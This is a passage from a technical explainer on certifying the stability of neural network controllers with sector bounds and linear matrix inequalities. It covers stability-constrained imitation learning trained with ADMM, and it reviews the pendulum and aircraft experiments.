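The condition disregards impossible pairs like (1, 0) by using a multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that scales the neuron's quadratic constraint before it is added to the change in V. The constraint with sector [0.5, 1] is −1 at (1, 0) and 0.125 at the true pair (1, 0.762). With λ = 1 the sums are −0.56 and −0.526, both negative. If the sum is negative for every pair, then V falls for every real pair, because the constraint adds a non-negative amount there. Control theorists call this step the S-procedure. It requires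 a solver to find a single set of multipliers that works for all pairs at once.

Each neuron has its own multiplier, and the solver chooses them all together with P. Let Dα, Dβ and Λ be the diagonal matrices of lower slopes, upper slopes and multipliers. The matrix R_V = [I, 0; N_ux, N_uw] turns the pair (x, w) into (x, u), and R_φ = [N_vx, N_vw; 0, I] turns it into (v, w). The decrease inequality is then

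R_Vᵀ[AᵀPA − P, AᵀPB; BᵀPA, BᵀPB]R_V + R_φᵀ[−2DαDβΛ, (Dα + Dβ)Λ; (Dα + Dβ)Λ, −2Λ]R_φ ≺ 0

Once the plant, the weights and the sectors are fixed, the stability condition is linear in P and Λ, so it is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). For the pendulum example, where the controller has two layers of ten neurons, the matrix has 22 rows and there are 23 unknowns, three in P and twenty multipliers in Λ.

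Λ can't have off-diagonal entries when inputs and outputs are measured from an equilibrium, even though every neuron has the same activation function. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (Pauli, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) points this out, although an earlier paper had claimed otherwise. For example, suppose two tanh neurons have equilibrium inputs 0 and 2. If both inputs rise by 1, the first output rises by 0.76 and the second by only 0.03, because the neurons are at different places on the tanh curve.

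### Keeping the state where the sectors hold

When the sectors are local, the decrease inequality alone does not certify a region of stability. In the example, P = 1 and λ = 1 satisfy the inequality, and so do P = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, because it still holds when both are scaled by the same positive factor. With P = 0.01, the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 is |x| ≤ 10, but a state starting at x = 10 grows without bound.

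The containment inequality prevents this. For each first-layer neuron i, with Wᵢ the i-th row of W¹ and v̄ᵢ the half-width of its interval, it requires

[v̄ᵢ², Wᵢ; Wᵢᵀ, P] ⪰ 0

where ⪰ 0 means that the quadratic form is never negative. The condition forces the ellipsoid to fit between the two parallel planes Wᵢx = ±v̄ᵢ. It is also linear in P. Only the first layer needs such a condition, since interval bound propagation guarantees the rest.

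In their imitation-learning paper, Yin and colleagues start instead from a set of allowed states, −h ≤ Hx ≤ h, enclose it in a box, and propagate that box through the whole network. Rows of H and entries of h then replace Wᵢ and v̄ᵢ in the containment inequality. The certified ellipsoid lies inside the allowed set, so the same two conditions also prove that the state stays within its limits, such as a maximum tilt.

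### The proof

Yin and colleagues prove that if some P ≻ 0 and some non-negative multipliers satisfy both inequalities, then the equilibrium is asymptotically stable and the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 lies inside its region of attraction. For an equilibrium at zero, the proof has four steps.

1. Every sector holds inside the ellipsoid. By the Schur complement condition, the containment inequality means WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ v̄ᵢ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (Wᵢx)² ≤ (WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ)(xᵀPx), which is at most v̄ᵢ² when xᵀPx ≤ 1. Every first-layer input is therefore inside its interval, and so are the inputs to all later layers.

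2. V falls at every step that starts in the ellipsoid. The decrease inequality is strict, so there is a small ε > 0 for which the quadratic form is at most −ε‖x‖². Evaluating the form at a state x and the network's actual activations w gives

   V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σλᵢsᵢ ≤ −ε‖x‖²

   where sᵢ is the value of neuron i's quadratic constraint. By the first step each sᵢ is non-negative, and so is each λᵢ. Hence V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ε‖x‖².

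3. The state never leaves. If V(x) ≤ 1, then V(x⁺) ≤ 1 as well. By induction, a state that starts in the ellipsoid is in it at every later time, so the bound from the second step applies at every later time too.

4. The state converges to zero. Let p be the largest eigenvalue of P, so that V(x) ≤ p‖x‖². Then V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − ε/p)V(x), and V shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step.

The argument is not circular, although the sectors justify the fall in V and the fall in V keeps the state where the sectors are valid, because it proceeds by induction over time. The starting state is in the ellipsoid by assumption. If the state is in the ellipsoid at step k, the sectors hold at that step, so V falls from step k to step k + 1 and the state stays in the ellipsoid. The intervals don't depend on the solver's answer, since one fixes them before running it, and the solver considers only ellipsoids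 that fit inside them.

The interval's width affects how large the ellipsoid can be, because widening it leaves more room for the ellipsoid but loosens the sector. Yin and colleagues suggest giving every first-layer neuron the same half-width, solving the semidefinite program for a range of half-widths and keeping the largest ellipsoid. For each half-width, the solver can minimise the trace of P, the sum of its diagonal entries, to make the ellipsoid large.

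### One neuron, worked through

For x⁺ = 1.2x + u and u = −0.8 tanh(x), with v̄ = 1.915 and the sector [0.5, 1], the two parts of the decrease inequality at P = 1 and λ = 1 are

[0.44, −0.96; −0.96, 0.64] + [−1, 1.5; 1.5, −2] = [−0.56, 0.54; 0.54, −1.36]

The sum is negative definite, since its top-left entry is negative and its determinant, 0.7616 − 0.2916 = 0.47, is positive. Its eigenvalues are about −0.29 and −1.63, so x² falls by at least 28% per step. P = 1 certifies only |x| ≤ 1, but the containment inequality holds for any P of at least 1/1.915² ≈ 0.273. Dividing both P and λ by 3.667 preserves the decrease inequality and certifies |x| ≤ 1.915.

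The interval can be widened to have any lower slope above 0.25, because with P = 1 the multiplier 16/15 keeps the matrix negative definite. At 0.25 the matrix becomes [−0.093, 0.373; 0.373, −1.493], whose determinant is zero, and no other multiplier makes it negative definite.

| Half-width v̄ | Lower slope of tanh | Certified region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | \|x\| ≤ 1 |
| 1.915 | 0.5 | \|x\| ≤ 1.915 |
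| 3 | 0.332 | \|x\| ≤ 3 |
| 3.9 | 0.256 | \|x\| ≤ 3.9 |
| 4.1 | 0.244 | none |

As the last row shows, the method gives no certificate when the interval is slightly too wide, not even one for the part that is stable.

The lower slope reaches 0.25 where tanh(x) = 0.25x, at x ≈ 3.997. This is also the true edge of the region of attraction, because growth and correction balance where 0.2x = 0.8 tanh(x), which is the same equation. Every output the sector allows has the form w = sx, with s between the lower slope and 1, and the next state is (1.2 − 0.8s)x. This is smaller than x in size exactly when s is between 0.25 and 2.75. The certificate finds the whole region here because the line with the lower slope meets the tanh curve at the end of the interval, so the real neuron reaches the worst case in the sector. For the controller u = −0.5 tanh(x) from the first section, the critical slope is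 0.4 and the boundary is again ±2.464.

With more than one state, the slope s can vary from step to step in a way that feeds an oscillation, so checking each fixed slope is no longer enough. The inequality requires one P that works for all slopes at once. The balanced pendulum with u = −tanh(θ) is an example that still goes well. The interval |θ| ≤ 1.06 gives a lower slope just above 0.74, and the matrix P = [13.44, 1; 1, 1] with the multiplier 2.1 gives

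[−2.170, 0.297, 2.912; 0.297, −0.428, −0.401; 2.912, −0.401, −3.916]

for the triple (θ, ω, w), which is negative definite. Containment here means that the ellipse must fit between θ = −1.06 and θ = 1.06, and the largest that does is xᵀPx ≤ 13.97. It includes a pendulum at rest at any tilt up to 58 degrees. In this linear model the controller can hold a pendulum at rest up to about 62 degrees, so the certificate comes close, though gravity on a real pendulum is weaker at such angles than the model assumes.

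### Why the lower slope can't be zero

With the global sector [0, 1], the matrix inequality for the one-neuron example has no solution. The sector contributes −2αβλ to the top-left entry, and this term is zero because α = 0. The entry is therefore 0.44P, which no choice of P > 0 or λ can make negative.

The same thing happens for any network. Suppose every lower slope is zero and set every activation output to zero, w = 0. Each quadratic constraint −2αβv² + 2(α + β)vw − 2w² is then exactly zero, so the constraints are satisfied whatever the state. The input u is also zero, and the next state is Ax. The decrease inequality covers this case along with all the others, so it implies

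xᵀ(AᵀPA − P)x < 0 for every x ≠ 0

This condition holds for some P ≻ 0 only if the plant is stable without control, by the Lyapunov test. The sector [0, 1] includes a network whose neurons always output zero, so a certificate for every network in the sector must cover that one too.

The failure occurs even if only one layer has all its lower slopes equal to zero. The neurons in earlier layers can follow the upper edge of their sectors, w = βv, while the outputs of that layer and all later ones are zero. Every constraint is then zero again, and so is the control input.

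Global sectors are therefore useless for the pendulum, which falls over by itself, and for the vehicle, whose distance from the lane edge doesn't return to its target while the wheels point straight ahead. Because the inequality is strict, a plant that neither drifts away nor returns also fails the test. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2024) proves a matching result for plants modelled by recurrent networks, which have memory between time steps. The activations are S-shaped curves in the global sector [0, 1]. The LMI has a solution only if a single quadratic Lyapunov function proves the loop stable both with the activations deleted and with each one replaced by the identity. The paper describes this global condition as often too conservative for practical use and develops conditions for a limited region instead.

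The restriction reflects a real limit of tanh networks. Their output is bounded, and no bounded input can return an exponentially growing plant to equilibrium from every starting state, as the one-neuron loops illustrate. Pauli and colleagues add that a network learns from data in a limited region and can behave unpredictably outside it, so it is unlikely to stabilise a plant from every starting state anyway.

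ReLU networks are different, because their output is unbounded and the sector description can reject a controller that works perfectly. Take

u = −0.5 max(0, x) + 0.5 max(0, −x)

This equals −0.5x for every x, and the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.7x. But both neurons have zero input at equilibrium, where ReLU's slope changes from 0 to 1, so its sector is [0, 1] on every interval around zero, however short. With lower slopes of zero, the inequality has no solution. Any ReLU network without biases has this problem on a plant that is unstable without control.

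Another reason shrinking the region can't help is that a loop with ReLUs and no biases is stable near the equilibrium only if it is stable everywhere. *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation* (Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues, 2024) proves this in continuous time. Doubling the starting state doubles the trajectory, so trajectories close to the equilibrium are scaled-down copies of distant ones. The same reasoning works in discrete time.

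More precise constraints can certify the ReLU pair. Nishinaka and colleagues describe ReLU exactly by w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0, and they also multiply conditions from different neurons. For the pair above, w₁ ≥ x and w₂ ≥ −x give (w₁ − x)(w₂ + x) ≥ 0. For the dead network the left side is −x², so this constraint excludes it. Adding this constraint and w₁w₂ ≥ 0, each with its own multiplier, makes the LMI feasible. Researchers are still finding tighter descriptions, such as those in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026), which link a neuron's behaviour at different time steps.

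If we can't find a solution to the LMI, we usually can't tell whether the loop is stable, but Nishinaka and colleagues can sometimes show that it is unstable. Whenever their LMI has no solution, a companion problem, the dual LMI, does have one. If the matrix that solves the dual has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a single column and its transpose, the loop is unstable. Part of that column is then a starting state from which the trajectory doesn't converge. They found such a starting state in an example with two state variables and five ReLUs.

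Biases can also help, because they move the kink away from the equilibrium. A ReLU neuron with an equilibrium input of 1 and an interval from −1 to 3 lies in the sector [0.5, 1] around its equilibrium point. If its input stays positive over the whole region, the neuron is the identity there, and both slopes equal 1. Hashemi and colleagues used this to certify a ReLU network with two layers of 32 neurons, trained to copy an MPC controller for an unstable plant whose eigenvalues are both 1.2. They bounded each neuron's input over a square region of states, −ε to ε in each coordinate, and assigned exact slopes to the neurons that were always on or always off. By bisection, they found that the LMI had a solution for ε up to 0.669. The MPC controller allowed states up to 5 in each coordinate.

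The controller can also have a direct linear path from state to input, as in Calafiore and El Ghaoui. With u = Kx plus the network's output, N_ux is K instead of zero, and setting all the activations to zero leaves the loop x⁺ = (A + BK)x. The global sector then requires this loop, rather than the plant itself, to be stable, so it can be used even when the plant is unstable. For x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = −0.5x − 0.3 tanh(x), the global sector, P = 1 and λ = 0.21 give the matrix [−0.51, 0; 0, −0.33], which proves stability from every starting state. The linear term stabilises the plant here, but an actuator with limited force would still restrict the region of starting states for which stability holds.

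The lower slopes also matter for training. The decrease inequality is an LMI only when the weights are fixed, since otherwise it contains products of the weights with P and Λ. Earlier work on training networks with bounded sensitivity to their inputs set every lower slope to zero, which makes the constraint convex in a suitable set of variables. Yin and colleagues don't do this because they consider it too coarse for stability.

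## How is the matrix inequality enforced while the network learns to imitate?

For a trained network, the unknowns in the decrease inequality are P and the multipliers. During training the weights are also unknown, so the inequality is no longer linear. Yin and colleagues describe each neuron differently to obtain a linear matrix inequality in new variables, then train the network while forcing its weights to agree with those variables.

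### Why the inequality stops being convex

For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the controller u = −k tanh(x) and the sector [0.5, 1], the decrease inequality is

[0.44P − λ, 1.5λ − 1.2kP; 1.5λ − 1.2kP, k²P − 2λ] ≺ 0

Every entry is linear in P and λ if k is a known number, but if k is unknown, the entries contain the products kP and k²P, and the solutions no longer form a convex set. For example, k = 0.5 with P = 10 and λ = 5 is a solution, and so is k = 2 with P = 1 and λ = 3. Their average, k = 1.25 with P = 5.5 and λ = 4, is not a solution because the bottom-right entry is 0.59. However, P = 1 and λ = 2 do certify the weight 1.25.

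For a linear controller u = Kx, the variables Q = P⁻¹ and L = KQ remove the products of unknowns. That step relies on the Schur complement, which can replace a squared unknown with linear entries only if the square has a plus sign in the expression that must be negative. For a neural network, each neuron's constraint adds −2αβλv² to the decrease inequality. Because v depends on the unknown weights and its square has a minus sign, the Schur complement cannot make this term linear.

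Setting every lower slope α to zero would remove the term, as *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) does for networks without a plant. Yin and colleagues need nonzero lower slopes to handle unstable plants, so they remove the minus sign another way.

### The loop transformation

The lines with slopes α and β form a wedge around the activation's graph. The loop transformation writes the neuron's output w as a point on the middle line of this wedge plus a remainder:

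w = ½(β − α)z + ½(α + β)v

The new variable z measures how far the output is from the middle line, in units that make z = v on the upper edge and z = −v on the lower edge. Substituting for w gives

w − αv = ½(β − α)(v + z) and βv − w = ½(β − α)(v − z)

The sector condition requires the product of these two factors, ¼(β − α)²(v² − z²), to be nonnegative, so |z| ≤ |v|. Every neuron now lies in the sector [−1, 1], whatever its original slopes were, and v² appears with a plus sign.

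In the example u = −0.8 tanh(x) with the sector [0.5, 1], the transformation is w = 0.25z + 0.75x. The real neuron has z = 4 tanh(x) − 3x, which is close to x near the equilibrium and reaches −x at x = 1.915, where the tanh curve meets the lower line. The input becomes u = −0.6x − 0.2z, and the closed loop is

x⁺ = 0.6x − 0.2z, with |z| ≤ |x|

The size of the next state is at most 0.6|x| + 0.2|x| = 0.8|x|, so the state shrinks by at least a fifth at each step. This holds as long as |x| ≤ 1.915, where the sector is valid.

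For a whole network, let C be the diagonal matrix of the middle slopes ½(α + β) and E the diagonal matrix of the half-widths ½(β − α), so that w = Ez + Cv. The network equations were u = N_ux x + N_uw w and v = N_vx x + N_vw w. Substituting for w in the second one puts v on both sides, and solving for it gives

v = (I − N_vw C)⁻¹(N_vx x + N_vw E z)

The inverse always exists for a feedforward network, because each layer's inputs depend only on earlier layers. Putting this v into the equation for u gives the same network in the form

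[u; v] = Ñ[x; z]

Yin and colleagues write Ñ = f(N). For two hidden layers without biases, its blocks are

- Ñ_ux = W³C₂W²C₁W¹
- Ñ_uz = [W³C₂W²E₁, W³E₂]
- Ñ_vx = [W¹; W²C₁W¹]
- Ñ_vz = [0, 0; W²E₁, 0]

where the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the parts of C and E that belong to each layer. The block Ñ_ux is the linear gain that results from replacing every activation by its middle line, which is −0.6 in the example. The original form had no such gain, because N_ux was zero.

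### From the transformed network to an LMI

Each neuron now satisfies v² − z² ≥ 0. Adding these constraints to the change in V, with the multipliers in Λ, gives the new decrease inequality: for every (x, z) other than zero,

V(x⁺) − V(x) + vᵀΛv − zᵀΛz < 0

With P = 1 and Λ = 0.125, the example's matrix is [−0.515, −0.12; −0.12, −0.085], which is negative definite. It is the earlier matrix for P = 1 and λ = 1 in new coordinates, because the constraint 2λ(w − αv)(βv − w) equals 2 · 0.25² · λ(v² − z²). The loop transformation therefore does not change the strength of the certificate.

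The pair (x⁺, v) is a linear function of (x, z), with the matrix

T = [A + BÑ_ux, BÑ_uz; Ñ_vx, Ñ_vz]

The inequality can then be written as Tᵀ diag(P, Λ) T − diag(P, Λ) ≺ 0. This has the same form as the Lyapunov test for a linear loop, with T in place of A + BK, so the same steps apply. Reversing the sign and taking the Schur complement gives

[diag(P, Λ), Tᵀ; T, diag(P⁻¹, Λ⁻¹)] ≻ 0

This is linear in Ñ but contains P and Λ together with their inverses. Let Q₁ = P⁻¹ and Q₂ = Λ⁻¹, and let Q be the block-diagonal matrix diag(Q₁, Q₂). Multiplying on both sides by diag(Q, I) leaves Q in both diagonal blocks and TQ below the diagonal. TQ contains products of Ñ and Q, and a final substitution gives them their own name, L = ÑQ, with blocks L₁ = Ñ_ux Q₁, L₂ = Ñ_uz Q₂, L₃ = Ñ_vx Q₁ and L₄ = Ñ_vz Q₂. The result is

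[Q₁, 0, (AQ₁ + BL₁)ᵀ, L₃ᵀ; 0, Q₂, (BL₂)ᵀ, L₄ᵀ; AQ₁ + BL₁, BL₂, Q₁, 0; L₃, L₄, 0, Q₂] ≻ 0

Every entry is linear in Q and L, so this is an LMI, and a solver can now search over the transformed network and its certificate together. From any solution one recovers P = Q₁⁻¹, Λ = Q₂⁻¹ and Ñ = LQ⁻¹. For the example, Q₁ = 1 and Q₂ = 5 give L = [−0.6, −1; 1, 0], and the matrix is

[1, 0, 0.6, 1; 0, 5, −1, 0; 0.6, −1, 1, 0; 1, 0, 0, 5]

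which is positive definite.

The state limits −h ≤ Hx ≤ h also become linear constraints on Q₁. The ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 lies inside the limits exactly when HᵢQ₁Hᵢᵀ ≤ hᵢ² for every row i. In the example, this means Q₁ ≤ 1.915² ≈ 3.67.

### The training problem

Yin and colleagues then train the network by solving

minimise η₁ · (imitation loss) − η₂ · log det Q₁

over the weights N and the matrices Q and L, subject to the LMI, the state limits and the equality f(N)Q = L.

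The first term is the behaviour-cloning loss. The second rewards a large certified region, whose volume is proportional to the square root of det Q₁, so raising log det Q₁ by 1 enlarges the volume by about 65%. The positive numbers η₁ and η₂ weight the two terms, and a larger η₂ favours a larger region over a more faithful imitation. Only the state limits keep the volume from growing without bound.

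Suppose the expert for the one-state plant is u = −0.25x, the copy has the form u = −k tanh(x), and the demonstrations are spread evenly over |x| ≤ 1.915. The least-squares fit is k ≈ 0.385, which gives a region of attraction that ends at about ±1.83 and so doesn't cover the interval. The constraint requires k to be between 0.4 and 2.2, so constrained training gives a k just above 0.4. If the state limits were ±3, the lower slope would be 0.332 and k would have to be above 0.60, further from the expert. Wider limits therefore make a larger region possible but reduce imitation accuracy, and the engineer has to choose them before training.

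### Why the equality constraint does so much

The network's layers, tanh activations and sector slopes enter the problem only through the equality f(N)Q = L. Without it, the LMI has solutions that correspond to no network. For example, setting L₂, L₃ and L₄ to zero turns the LMI into the one for linear controllers, and L₁ = KQ₁ solves it for any gain K that stabilises the plant. But L₃ = 0 means Ñ_vx = 0, which for a layered network requires W¹ = 0. A network with W¹ = 0 and no biases always outputs zero, so it can't implement a nonzero K.

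In the pendulum network of Yin and colleagues, which has one input, two states and twenty neurons, Ñ has 21 rows and 22 columns, or 462 entries. The semidefinite program treats all 462 as free. The equality has to impose the network's layered structure, which forces 300 entries to be zero and leaves the other 162 determined by only 130 weights.

If some linear gain stabilises the plant, some network satisfies both the LMI and the equality. Small inner weights and large outer weights keep each tanh on the nearly straight part of its curve, so the network behaves almost like that gain. For example, the controller u = −5 tanh(0.1x) stays within 1.3% of −0.5x for |x| ≤ 1.915, and the lower slope of its tanh is 0.988. The training problem therefore has a solution, although that solution may imitate the expert badly. This argument requires that the network's output can be as large as necessary.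 Yin and colleagues can include input limits by applying tanh to the output layer as well, and then there may be no solution.

The equality also has to account for the sector bounds, which change with the weights. Computing f(N) starts with interval bound propagation, which uses the current weights to get the slopes α and β. The slopes give C and E, which are needed to compute Ñ with the formulas above. The weights therefore affect Ñ both directly and through the slopes.

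If the slope bounds are outdated, the calculation can certify an unsafe controller. Suppose training changes u = −0.8 tanh(x) into u = −0.32 tanh(2.5x), which has the same slope at zero. With the old sector [0.5, 1], the calculation still gives a state that shrinks by a fifth at each step for |x| ≤ 1.915. But the neuron's input now ranges over ±4.79, where the lower slope is 0.209, and the real region of attraction ends at about ±1.60. A system started between 1.60 and 1.915 would not return to equilibrium, despite its certificate.

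Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same LMI in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* to train controllers that make wind turbines support the frequency of a small power grid. They describe the slopes as chosen for the given activation function. In that case, the guarantee depends on whether the chosen slopes are still valid for the final weights.

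### The training algorithm

Randomly chosen starting weights generally don't satisfy the LMI and the equality together, as Kamal and colleagues point out. Yin and colleagues therefore use ADMM to close the gap gradually, as Havens and Hu do for linear controllers. The augmented loss is

η₁ · (imitation loss) − η₂ · log det Q₁ + tr(Yᵀ(f(N)Q − L)) + (ρ/2)‖f(N)Q − L‖²

where Y and ρ are again the running corrections and the penalty weight, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The algorithm repeats four steps:

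1. **Update the weights.** Hold Q, L and Y fixed and reduce the augmented loss by gradient steps on N.
2. **Update the certificate.** Hold the new weights fixed and minimise the augmented loss over Q and L, subject to the LMI and the state limits.
3. **Test for convergence.** Stop if ‖f(N)Q − L‖ is at most a chosen tolerance σ.
4. **Update the corrections.** Otherwise, add ρ(f(N)Q − L) to Y and return to step 1.

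The first step trains the network by gradient-based supervised learning, with two extra loss terms that pull f(N) towards the current LQ⁻¹. In the second step f(N) is fixed, so the objective is convex in Q and L and a semidefinite solver can minimize it. As the network grows, the solver must handle thousands of unknowns.

In the one-state example, the imitation loss pulls k towards 0.385, while the certificate step returns matrices that correspond to a stable loop. If the algorithm converges, the growing corrections make k and the matrices agree on a value just above 0.4.

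### What each step guarantees

In the weight update, gradient descent almost surely reaches a local minimum if it runs long enough. East (2021), in *Imitation Learning of Stabilizing Policies for Nonlinear Systems*, points out that the main difference from the linear case is that the algorithm must repeatedly solve a nonconvex problem, and can solve it only locally. The certificate update, however, always finds the global optimum of its own problem, and its Q and L satisfy the LMI.

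Q and L certify the matrix LQ⁻¹, not the network. With a linear controller, one can stop early and use LQ⁻¹ as the gain, but LQ⁻¹ usually lacks the zeros that a layered network needs, so it can't replace the network's weights. The LMI in the certificate update has a solution whenever a linear gain can stabilise the plant, whatever the network's weights are, so the only sign that training is failing is a mismatch that doesn't shrink.

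There is no proof that the whole loop converges. For linear controllers, East cites a proof that ADMM converges if the penalty ρ is large enough, though not necessarily to the best controller. That proof applies to equalities such as KQ = L, which are linear in K when Q is fixed and linear in Q when K is fixed. It does not cover f(N)Q = L, which is not linear in the weights even when Q is fixed.

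General convergence results for ADMM don't cover this training problem. Yin and colleagues refer to *Global Convergence of ADMM in Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization* (2015), which extends the theory to many nonconvex objectives but still requires the constraint between the blocks of variables to be linear. *Convergent Proximal Multiblock ADMM for Nonconvex Dynamics-Constrained Optimization* (2025) notes that nonlinear constraints have been studied even less. Most proofs need two conditions, which *Dual Descent ALM and ADMM* (2021) calls almost necessary. The variables updated last must be able to correct any mismatch in the equality, and their part of the objective must be smooth, with no hard constraints. The training problem meets the first condition because L appears alone on one side of the equality, but it fails the second because Q and L must satisfy an LMI.

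*Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Nonlinear Matrix Decompositions* (2025) proves a weaker kind of convergence for the similar constraint T = WH, where all three matrices are unknown. Under two extra assumptions, some subsequence of the iterates approaches a stationary point, where no small change improves the result to first order. Convergence is also a practical concern, since *A two-level distributed algorithm for nonconvex constrained optimization* (2019) cites cases in which ADMM diverged on nonconvex problems.

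ADMM often works well without a full proof. East extended the linear method to plants whose equations are polynomials and tested it on a two-state plant with a linear expert. From ten random starting points, with 10, 100 or 1,000 demonstrations, ADMM came close to the expert within a few iterations, while projected gradient descent often got stuck. But every step in that test was a convex problem, which is not the case when the controller is a network.

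Yin and colleagues state that any converged solution gives a network with stability and safety guarantees. This is correct if f(N)Q = L holds exactly, but the stopping test allows a small mismatch. A strict LMI tolerates some mismatch, and how much depends on the margin by which the solution satisfies it. Training tends to leave little margin, because the imitation loss and the volume term both push the solution towards the boundary of the LMI's feasible set. In the one-state example, the certificate might correspond to k = 0.401 while the weights have reached only k = 0.39. The matrices f(N) and LQ⁻¹ then differ by less than 0.01, yet the network's region of attraction ends at ±1.86, short of the certified ±1.915.

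*Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* checks the network separately in every round of ADMM. With the weights frozen, the algorithm recomputes f(N), including the sector bounds, and solves a convex problem for the largest ellipsoid that satisfies the LMI with f(N)Q = L as an exact constraint. Training ends only when ADMM has converged and this problem has a solution. The certificate then holds, up to the solver's numerical tolerance, regardless of how the algorithm arrived at the weights.

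### Why the biases are zero

Yin and colleagues remove all biases because requiring a network with biases to output zero at x = 0 is a nonconvex constraint. They leave open whether a less restrictive convex condition exists.

A tanh network without biases is an odd function, so reversing the sign of the state reverses the sign of the control input. It can't copy an expert that treats the two sides differently. If the expert applies −0.5x for positive x and −0.3x for negative x, and the data are symmetric, the network can do no better than −0.4x on both sides. A vehicle that should steer more cautiously towards the edge of a road than away from it would pose the same problem. Each first-layer neuron is also steepest along a line or plane through the equilibrium, so the network can't simply place a bend where the expert's behaviour changes, such as where an MPC law reaches an input limit.

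The hidden layers can have nonzero biases. The reaction–diffusion method keeps them and sets the output bias to minus the value that the rest of the output layer produces at x = 0. The network then outputs zero at x = 0 for any weights, so no constraint is needed to enforce this. The extra nonlinearity matters little because the weight update is nonconvex anyway.

A hidden bias makes the certificate looser because the neuron no longer sits at the centre of the tanh curve at equilibrium, which widens its sector. For the controller u = −k(tanh(x + 1) − tanh(1)) on |x| ≤ 1.915, the sector's slopes run from about 0.12 to 0.82, compared with 0.5 to 1 without the bias. The method certifies the biased controller only for k between about 1.65 and 2.7, compared with 0.4 to 2.2 for the unbiased one.

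## What did the imitation-learning experiments achieve, and were the trained networks certified?

Yin and colleagues tested their method in simulation on an inverted pendulum, the pitching motion of an aircraft, and a vehicle following a straight lane. Each run produced a network that imitates its expert and an ellipsoid of starting states from which the closed loop should return to equilibrium while staying within the state limits. But the mismatches they report between the final weights and the matrix that satisfied the LMI are not zero, and they describe no separate check of the finished networks.

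All the networks have two tanh layers and no biases, and the imitation loss always has weight η₁ = 100. The last column gives the residual mismatch ‖f(N) − LQ⁻¹‖.

| Plant | Expert | Neurons | Region weight η₂ | ADMM iterations | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | explicit MPC | 10 + 10 | 5 | 16 | 0.17 |
| Aircraft | LQR | 16 + 16 | 5 | 20 | not reported |
| Aircraft | LQR | 16 + 16 | 20 | 20 | not reported |
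| Vehicle | explicit MPC | 10 + 10 | 100 | 20 | 0.14 |
| Vehicle | explicit MPC | 10 + 10 | 500 | 20 | 0.08 |

None of the experiments by Yin and colleagues includes a neural network trained without the constraint, so they don't show whether plain imitation would have been unstable or how much the constraint reduced accuracy. Havens and Hu did include an unconstrained baseline for linear controllers, and found that plain fitting often failed.

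### The pendulum

The experiment limits the pendulum's tilt to ±2.5 radians and its angular velocity to ±6 radians per second. A tilt of 2.5 radians (143 degrees) is well past horizontal, where the linear model no longer resembles a real pendulum. In the plot, the network's ellipse fits tightly inside the rectangle of allowed states.

This result reflects the limits more than the network. In the linear model, the torque acts only on the velocity, so the next tilt is θ + 0.02ω whatever the controller does. An ellipse that the state never leaves must therefore lean slightly, so that a pendulum at its largest tilt is already moving back toward upright. The lean makes the ellipse's area less than 0.1% smaller than that of the largest ellipse that fits in the rectangle. Even a linear controller can come that close to the largest area, so if the limits were twice as wide, the certified region could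 be too.

However, the largest ellipse leaves the controller little freedom. A linear controller keeps the state inside that ellipse only if it applies between about 0.74 and 0.95 newton-metres per radian of tilt, and below 0.735 the pendulum falls over. With an ellipse 2% smaller in area, the controller can apply as much as 2.2. A training objective that rewards a larger ellipse can therefore push the controller towards the edge of stability for a very small increase in area.

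### The aircraft and the "larger" region

The second plant is a linear model of NASA's Generic Transport Model, a commercial aircraft at 5.5% scale. The state consists of the angle of attack α (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the pitch rate q, and the input u is the elevator deflection:

α⁺ = 0.935α + 0.019q − 0.006u

q⁺ = −0.907α + 0.913q − 1.120u

The limits are ±2 radians and ±3 radians per second. Yin and colleagues trained one network with η₂ = 5 and another with η₂ = 20. The second had the larger ellipse, but its outputs were further from the expert's data. Both ellipses were larger than the one drawn for the LQR expert, and they present this as evidence that their method can improve on the stability of a suboptimal expert.

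But the expert's stability could not be improved. An LQR controller on a linear plant brings the state back to equilibrium from every starting point. Yin and colleagues define the region of attraction as the allowed states from which the closed loop converges, so the expert's region is the entire rectangle, and no ellipse inside it can be larger.

This plant is stable without a controller. Its eigenvalues have magnitude 0.93, so its uncontrolled oscillations shrink to about 3% of their original size within a second. A tanh network's output is bounded, so no choice of weights could make the state grow without limit. At worst, a network that imitated the expert badly could keep the aircraft oscillating.

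Comparing the ellipses shows how well each controller keeps the state within its limits. If the aircraft starts at α = 2 and q = 0 and the elevator stays still, the pitch rate is −1.81 after one step and −3.35 after two. The second value is outside the limit, so the ellipse has to exclude starting states like this one, even though the aircraft later settles. For the uncontrolled aircraft, the largest ellipse that the state never leaves has about 35% of the area of the largest ellipse that fits in the rectangle.

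A linear controller can reach 100%. With u = −0.81α + 0.815q, the pitch rate is zero after one step and the angle of attack is about 0.94 times its previous value, so a state in the largest ellipse stays in it. The LQR expert is also linear. Its ellipse is smaller because its cost function penalises large states and inputs but contains no limits. The controller that reaches 100% also needs elevator deflections of up to 2.9 radians (168 degrees), more than any aircraft allows. Yin and colleagues describe no elevator limit in this experiment, so the volume term can favour a larger ellipse that requires more control effort than a real aircraft could supply.

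This also explains the trade-off between the two networks. To enlarge the ellipse, the network has to depart from the expert's data, because it must stop the pitch rate from overshooting in states where the expert lets it overshoot.

### The vehicle

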